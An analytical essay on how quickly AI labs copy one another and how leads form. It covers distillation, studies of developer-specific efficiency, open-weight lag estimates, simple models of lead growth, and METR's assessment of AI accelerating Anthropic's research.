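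o1 was a big advance for a language model. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since o1's release, compared with six for models that don't reason in this way. The idea still spread within months, even though OpenAI hid o1's chains of thought. Estimates of the delay depend on the tests used. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds that DeepSeek's R1 matched the o1 preview on the day R1 was released, 130 days after the preview. Cloutier and colleagues used a different set of tests, on which R1 was still 12 points behind. By their measure, DeepSeek didn't catch up until it released an improved version in May 2025, eight and a half months after the preview.

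### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation means training one model on another's output. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. DeepSeek showed how well it works for reasoning by training several of Alibaba's Qwen models on R1's answers. The scores below come from Epoch AI. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and size is the number of parameters a model uses for each token.

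| Model | Size | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen trained on R1's answers | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Same | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Same | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Same | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

A rival can get most of R1's ability at mathematics by training its own model on R1's output, provided that model is not too small. This takes only about four billion tokens, compared with the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used for the base model.

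Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that, in the same month, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek was using new, disguised methods to extract answers from OpenAI's models and train R1's successor. These accusations concern later models, so they do not settle how DeepSeek made R1.

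A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents found that Chinese organizations were using the output of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways, partly to make up for restrictions on buying chips (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

American developers also borrow from Chinese ones. DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on them.

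Epoch AI estimates that distillation can make a lab's compute go several times further, though probably not the ten times that poorer labs would need to catch up. The evidence is thin because the gain varies enormously between benchmarks. Distilled models also tend to do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge.

Unlike other kinds of copying, distillation can reproduce a leader's abilities without teaching the rival how the leader achieved them. When the leader improves its method, the rival has to collect a new set of answers, and it can't start until the leader lets people use the new model. A laboratory that relied on distillation alone would therefore always be behind. R1's published recipe also gave rivals the method, which they could then improve.

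### How much of the difference is secret

If leading laboratories have valuable ideas that nobody has copied, they should get better results than others from the same compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for this in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted the equation

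ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)) = *β*₀ + *β* log₁₀ *c* + *δ* + *ν* + *ε*.

*y* is the model's score, adjusted for guessing, and *c* is its training compute. *δ* depends only on when the model came out, so it measures progress that all developers share. *ν* depends only on who made the model, and *ε* is the variation the other terms don't explain. The left side is the log odds of a correct answer, which keeps predicted scores between 0 and 100%.

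Dividing an effect by *β* gives the equivalent increase in compute, in powers of ten. With *β* estimated at 0.79, Microsoft's developer effect of 1.41 means that it got as much from its compute as a typical small developer would get from about 60 times as much (10^(1.41/0.79)). Nvidia's effect was very slightly larger, while DeepSeek's was equivalent to only 2.3 times as much compute. Shared progress over the whole period was equivalent to 7.5 times as much.

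Mertens and colleagues then split up two kinds of improvement, measured in the units of the equation's left side:

| Source of the change | Best model, from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model scoring 15%, from Flan UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

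The best model's training compute grew about 5,000-fold, which alone predicts a larger improvement than actually occurred. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of frontier performance to compute. Developers' own methods mattered much more in small models, where they helped cut the compute needed for a modest score by a factor of 50.

A developer effect includes anything that makes one company's models better for their compute, such as cleaner data, careful engineering, or answers from a stronger model, so it does not prove that the company has a secret insight. Microsoft, for example, publicly said that it trained its small Phi models largely on text that OpenAI's models had written for the purpose. Microsoft's compute total does not include the compute that went into OpenAI's models.

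Minitron 4B shows the same problem. Mertens and colleagues estimate compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Their figure for Minitron, 10²¹·⁴ operations, implies only about 100 billion tokens, far fewer than developers normally use to train a model from scratch. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and retraining what was left. The figure evidently omits the compute used to train the larger model, so part of the 50-fold saving comes from that omission.

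Models from the same company also differ widely. After removing the average effect of each major developer and period, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. A company's secret method should help most of its models, so a spread this wide suggests that efficiency depends a lot on what each model was for and how well its training happened to go.

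The estimates are weakest for the companies people most want to know about. OpenAI's developer effect is about tenfold, but the range within two standard errors runs from about one-fifth to about 600-fold. The effects for Anthropic and for Elon Musk's company xAI are just as uncertain. The compute figures for several of the largest closed models are also estimates made by outsiders. When Mertens and colleagues left those models out, compute was still the main source of progress at the frontier.

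The 80% to 90% figure is also weaker evidence about the value of insights than it seems. An idea that every developer already uses cannot explain differences between developers. Nearly all these models are Transformers, so Mertens and colleagues count the Transformer's large and growing advantage over older designs as a return on compute. They also excluded ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on the compute used while answering. With those models included, scale explained somewhat less of the progress at the frontier. The study therefore supports the narrower claim that between 2022 and early 2025, few developers of ordinary language models had a method that rivals hadn't copied and that was worth as much as a large advantage in compute.

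### How far behind open-weight models are

The time open-weight models take to match closed ones is a rough measure of how fast advances spread. The newest figures come from Raschka, who compares each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

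These gaps depend on when they are measured. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released it on 4 November, and the gap grew by a day each day afterward. For earlier models, Raschka gives gaps at release of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 95 days for Kimi K3, in addition to the 130 days for R1.

Other measurements mostly find a longer delay:

| Source | What it measures | Delay |
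|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months |
| Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) | Length of tasks that models can finish | 4.4 months |
| Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |

The measured delay also depends on the kind of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on those with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can practise for a public test, so private tests are probably the better guide to how much of an ability has spread.

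Cloutier and colleagues think copying is getting faster. In their tests, open-weight developers took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, but only 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and six to match GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues use these last two models to mark the start of the period of AI agents. They say the time has halved with each new kind of model, but this trend has only three points, and they chose both the starting models and the tests.

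All these delays are measured from one public release to another, which can hide part of the leader's advantage. OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public 218 days after it finished training the model, according to Cloutier and colleagues, and could use it internally during that time. Open-weight developers also need time between training and release, but if they need less than the leader, the true delay is longer than the published one.

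scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, adds that people confuse two different gaps. One can ask how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, or how long the follower will need to reach where the leader is now. Raschka's 93 days answers the question about the past. The answer about the future could be quite different if, for example, the follower cannot get enough chips, or if the leader's latest improvement came from an idea that nobody else has worked out.

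## How quickly a lead can grow

One lab's lead over another can be measured by the gap between their scores on the same test, by time, or by compute-equivalent gain. The lead in time is either how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level or how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Compute-equivalent gain here means how many times as much compute the follower's methods would need to match the leader's model.

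A leader's advantage in score can shrink while its advantage in compute stays the same. Mertens and colleagues found that ten times more compute adds 0.79 to the log odds of a correct answer. Suppose the leader always has ten times as much compute as the follower. When the follower gets 50% of the questions right, the leader gets 69%, a lead of 19 points. When the follower gets 95%, the leader gets just under 98%, a lead of less than 3 points, but the follower still needs ten times as much compute to catch up.

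A lead measured in time also depends on how fast models are improving. On Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, 6.6 points above the best model from any other company. That gap amounted to 13 months of progress at the six points a year typical of models without o1's kind of reasoning, but less than six months at the 14 points a year that reasoning models brought. DeepSeek's R1 passed o1-mini after 130 days.

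### A lead with a fixed copying lag

Suppose the leader improves by *g* points a year, and its rivals match everything it does after a copying lag of *T* years. After *t* years the leader has gained *gt* points and the rivals have gained *g*(*t* − *T*), so the lead is

*gt* − *g*(*t* − *T*) = *gT*.

If the leader improves by 14 points a year and the follower is four months behind, the lead is 4.7 points, and it stays that size however long the leader keeps improving at that rate. If progress becomes twice as fast and the lag is still four months, the lead doubles to 9.3 points.

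If the leader finds an insight worth *J* points, its lead rises to *gT* + *J*, then falls back to *gT* when the rivals copy the insight. If *J* is 10, the lead is 14.7 points for four months and then 4.7 again. The extra lead lasts as long as the rivals take to copy the insight, regardless of the size of *J*.

The rivals need only four months to reach the same level, even though those 14.7 points equal more than a year of progress at the usual 14 points a year. For the same reason, AlphaGo Zero's ten-year jump was not a ten-year lead.

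This section has so far assumed that only one laboratory finds insights. If several are equally good at it, luck decides who is ahead. Suppose that four laboratories together find four insights a year, at random times, and that each insight takes six months to copy. On average, each laboratory then has half an insight that the others lack, and the chance that at least one laboratory has three or more at any given moment is about 6%. If copying takes two years instead, the chance is 79%. Slow copying can therefore produce large leads by luck alone, but the lead will keep passing from one laboratory to another.

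### What makes a lead keep growing

Rivals stay a fixed time behind the leader if they can copy any number of insights at once, but they may not have enough people or compute for that. Suppose the leader finds an insight every three months, and its rivals need four months to copy each one and can work on only one at a time. The leader finds four a year and the rivals copy three, so they fall behind by one more insight every year. Distillation could clear this backlog, because a rival that trains on the leader's answers gets some of the benefit of all the leader's insights at once.

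A lead can also grow without secrets if the value of an insight rises with compute. A leader with 100 times its rival's compute would have about 27% lower excess loss than the rival if both trained LSTMs, and about 34% lower if both trained Transformers, based on the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured. The rival would therefore fall relatively further behind even if it switched to Transformers on the same day as the leader. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with more compute more than smaller ones.

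One such insight widens the gap only once. For the gap to keep growing, the leader must keep increasing its compute advantage or find more such insights. Mertens and colleagues think a company or country is unlikely to stay dominant without better access to compute. They also doubt that compute can keep growing at its past rate. If that growth slows, progress at the frontier will depend more on better methods, and methods that only the leader has will account for more of any lead.

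The other way for a lead to keep growing is for progress to speed up further progress. Ordinary exponential growth is not enough. If a system's effectiveness grows as *A*₀*e*^(*gt*) and a rival follows *T* years behind, the leader is always

*A*₀*e*^(*gt*) / *A*₀*e*^(*g*(*t* − *T*)) = *e*^(*gT*)

times as effective. The time *t* has cancelled out. If effectiveness doubles every year and the rival is six months behind, the ratio is always 2^0.5, or about 1.41.

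The ratio does grow if the growth rate rises as the system improves. Suppose the growth rate is proportional to effectiveness, so that d*A*/d*t* = *kA*². Solving this gives

*A* = 1 / (*k*(*t** − *t*)),

where *t** is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. The leader is now

1 + *T*/(*t** − *t*)

times as effective as a rival that follows *T* years behind. With a lag of six months, the ratio develops like this:

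| Time left before *t** | Leader's effectiveness compared with the rival's |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.1 times |
| 1 year | 1.5 times |
| 3 months | 3 times |
| 1 month | 7 times |

The rival always copies everything exactly six months later and still ends up far behind. No real system can follow this formula to infinity, because chips, experiments or good ideas would run short first. The size of the lead depends on how long the acceleration lasts before then.

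### Leapfrogging and catching up

Economists have studied the related question of whether a firm that has fallen behind has any reason to keep trying. Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, considered firms racing for a single patent. If progress is steady and each firm can immediately see what the other is doing, even a tiny head start decides the race. The follower knows that the leader would respond to any extra effort and still finish first, so it drops out rather than waste money. The leader then no longer has to hurry.

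The follower has a reason to keep competing if it can leapfrog the leader. It might speed up before the leader notices, or the project might have several stages, so that one lucky discovery puts the follower ahead. The firms then compete intensely while they are close, but a follower that is far enough behind still gives up.

AI labs keep much of their work secret and can't predict their discoveries, so one lab can overtake another through either architectural insight or accumulated engineering detail. DeepMind, for example, overtook the older Go programs without matching their accumulated detail.

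In *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*, Aghion, Harris, Howitt and Vickers (2001) assume that a follower must draw level with the leader before passing it, and that the firms keep competing after every step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two level firms each earn a profit of 1 because they force each other's prices down. If one moves a step ahead, it earns 10 and the other earns nothing. Moving ahead therefore adds 9 to a level firm's profit, while catching up adds only 1 to a follower's, so firms try hardest when they are level. A leader that already earns nearly all the available profit has little reason to take another step.

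In the model, a little copying speeds up progress because followers catch up with the leader more often, but too much copying slows progress because getting ahead then brings almost no reward.

Recent competition between language models looks more like this pattern than like DeepMind's entry into Go. DeepSeek, for instance, had to build a reasoning model like o1 before it could compete with OpenAI on reasoning. This model of competition may also explain why companies with nearly equal products spend so much on improving them. But it assumes that being ahead doesn't make the leader's next step easier, so it leaves out the possibility that an AI system speeds up the research on its successor.

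### Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra

Between September 2024 and June 2026, 13 models set a record on the Epoch AI index. Ten came from OpenAI, two from Google and one from Anthropic. Google's first record lasted 16 days and its second 23 days before OpenAI took the lead again.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Two days later, Epoch AI's newsletter gave it a score of 174, compared with 169 for the previous best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, a five-point lead equals a little over four months of progress. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that by 17 November OpenAI's newer model had roughly tied with Anthropic's.

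OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Fable 5.2 came out. Training alone might take about three months, so OpenAI could not have copied Fable 5.2 and must have been working on its own model long before. The two labs had also released models days apart in September, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on the 1st and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the 3rd, according to Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026).

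The two companies' models also have different strengths. GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but scored 164 points to Fable 5.1's 167 in software engineering (Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have the same weakness. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it bad at software engineering. If OpenAI had imitated Anthropic's latest model, one would expect OpenAI's models to do well at what that model does best. This doesn't rule out older borrowing, since both companies could have built on the same published papers or hired people who knew the other's methods.

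Dividing a lead in score by the usual pace of progress can be very misleading when rivals work in parallel. Fable 5.2 was four months ahead of the public trend, but that is weak evidence of how far Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, which may already have had an equally good model waiting for release.

Five points is also close to the smallest difference the index can measure. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, the record holder in June, runs from 159.3 to 165.8, more than six points. Scores can also change later. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points, three fewer than the November newsletter did, presumably because Epoch AI re-estimates the scale as new results come in.

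Release dates can hide a lead as well as exaggerate one. Suppose one laboratory finishes a model in March, another finishes an equally good one in October, and both release their models in the same week of November. The public sees a tie, but the first laboratory has had its model seven months longer. It could have used the model for its own research the whole time, as OpenAI could with GPT-4. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that Anthropic also had unreleased models in the autumn of 2026.

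### When AI speeds up AI research

In October, Google DeepMind found that AI was not significantly speeding up its own research. If that is right, AI was doing little to extend Google's lead or help it catch up. In November, Google DeepMind's Kavukcuoglu called AI's help a major factor, and if he was right, AI may already be changing how fast leads form. Neither statement included a measurement of how much faster Google was moving in November.

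METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on models, compute and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR's main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports an estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace of improvement, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that the data may understate how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or that other companies may tune their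 models more closely to benchmarks.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. Lorica reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently believes that it knows something useful that its rivals have not yet copied.

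Part of the acceleration may be Anthropic catching up. Todd raised this possibility in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, because Anthropic had been behind on Epoch AI's index before its burst of progress in 2026. The public scores partly support him. Between late September 2025 and early June 2026, the score of Anthropic's best model rose 15.6 points, from 146.9 to 162.5, while the best score from any other company rose from 150.0 to 161.7. So about a quarter of Anthropic's gain consisted of closing the gap and moving slightly ahead. The other companies were also improving a little faster than the usual 14 points a year.

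If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (She works at METR but did not take part in its assessment.) A model's capability depends on its training compute and on the methods that make good use of it. Suppose each had supplied half of the earlier growth. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, methods must improve three times as fast for total growth to double, because their contribution has to rise from half of the earlier total to one and a half times that total.

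Better methods in turn need both researchers' work and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are equally important, so that the rate of improvement is proportional to

√(labour × experiment compute).

If compute for experiments stays the same, researchers must get nine times as much done for methods to improve three times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up, Cotra puts the required productivity multiplier at four to nine. She raises it to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's employees informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive.

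The agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than it looks. If labour mattered twice as much as experiment compute, improving methods three times as fast would take only 3^1.5, or about 5.2, times as much work. People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In an experiment that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster when they had been 19% slower, though the tools have improved a great deal since then.

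Whether each advance takes less time than the last depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose each advance doubles the speed of research, and the next advance needs *r* times as much research as the last. Each advance then takes *r*/2 times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months and *r* is 1, the next ones take six months, three months and so on, and the infinite series takes two years in total. If *r* is 2, every advance takes 12 months. If *r* is 3, the second takes 18 months and the third 27.

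Cotra considers further acceleration a reasonable default and writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws a similar conclusion from METR's report, which found no clear bottleneck. He says one might still appear, or the estimates might be wrong.

We cannot determine *r* from a single year of faster progress, because a change from one steady pace to another would at first look much like the start of a runaway acceleration. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Progress had sped up on three of the measures, apparently because of reasoning models, and for those three, two separate straight lines predicted best. That fits a single change of pace better than continuous acceleration, though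 it doesn't rule out a second change since then.

When a laboratory doubles its pace with AI, its lead grows only until its rivals, which also have AI, do the same. Suppose two laboratories are level and each gains 14 points a year. One doubles its pace, and the other does the same six months later. By then the first is seven points ahead, and it keeps that lead. At the new pace of 28 points a year, seven points is three months of progress. If the second laboratory never speeds up, the gap grows by 14 points every year.

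Public scores in November 2026 showed no such gap, with Anthropic and OpenAI roughly level. OpenAI may have sped up at about the same time, or Anthropic's true acceleration may have been nearer the bottom of METR's range. Anthropic could also have had a much better model that it had not released. METR's staff saw data that might settle this, but they had no comparable access to OpenAI's models.

### Ideas that need more compute

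AI systems that do research much faster than people would still need compute to test their ideas. A software intelligence explosion is a runaway improvement in AI without any increase in total compute. Forethought finds that scale-dependent insights could make such an explosion either less or more likely.

If the past is a good guide, compute limits make a rapidly growing lead less likely. For models limited to 10¹⁸ operations, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months between 2017 and 2025, instead of every seven, and almost all of that progress came from the switch to Transformers. Without another change of that size, progress at fixed compute would be even slower.

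But scale-dependent insights also make the past a worse guide. Forethought pictures ideas in separate pools, each worth exploring only once compute reaches a certain level. Some pools may contain more ideas than others. If training runs grew to 10³² operations before an explosion began, AI researchers might find many insights that are useless at today's scale of about 10²⁷.

This picture could also help explain why OpenAI and Anthropic keep reaching similar levels at similar times. If more compute makes particular ideas easy to notice, labs that reach the same scale around the same time will tend to find them around the same time, without any copying. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had thought of the Transformer. By 2026, a good Transformer would be 1,000 times as efficient as an LSTM, and even a badly built one might be 100 times as efficient, so somebody would surely notice.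 Keeping such an idea secret protects the leader mainly against rivals with less compute.

The same reasoning applies to proposals to slow AI down. One proposed international agreement would limit training runs to 10²⁴ operations. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, as the proposal assumes, then within five years a run at the limit could do what now takes about 240 times as much compute. The agreement would therefore also restrict research on algorithms, which even its supporters expect to be controversial. If most insights depend on scale, the limit itself should slow this decline, and there is less need to restrict research.

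The opposite policy, slowing progress in algorithms while letting compute grow, looks harder. A plan called AI 2040 would do this, allowing training runs to grow from 10²⁶ operations to 10³² by 2035. Forethought doubts it would work, because every increase in compute would make the remaining insights more valuable and easier to find.
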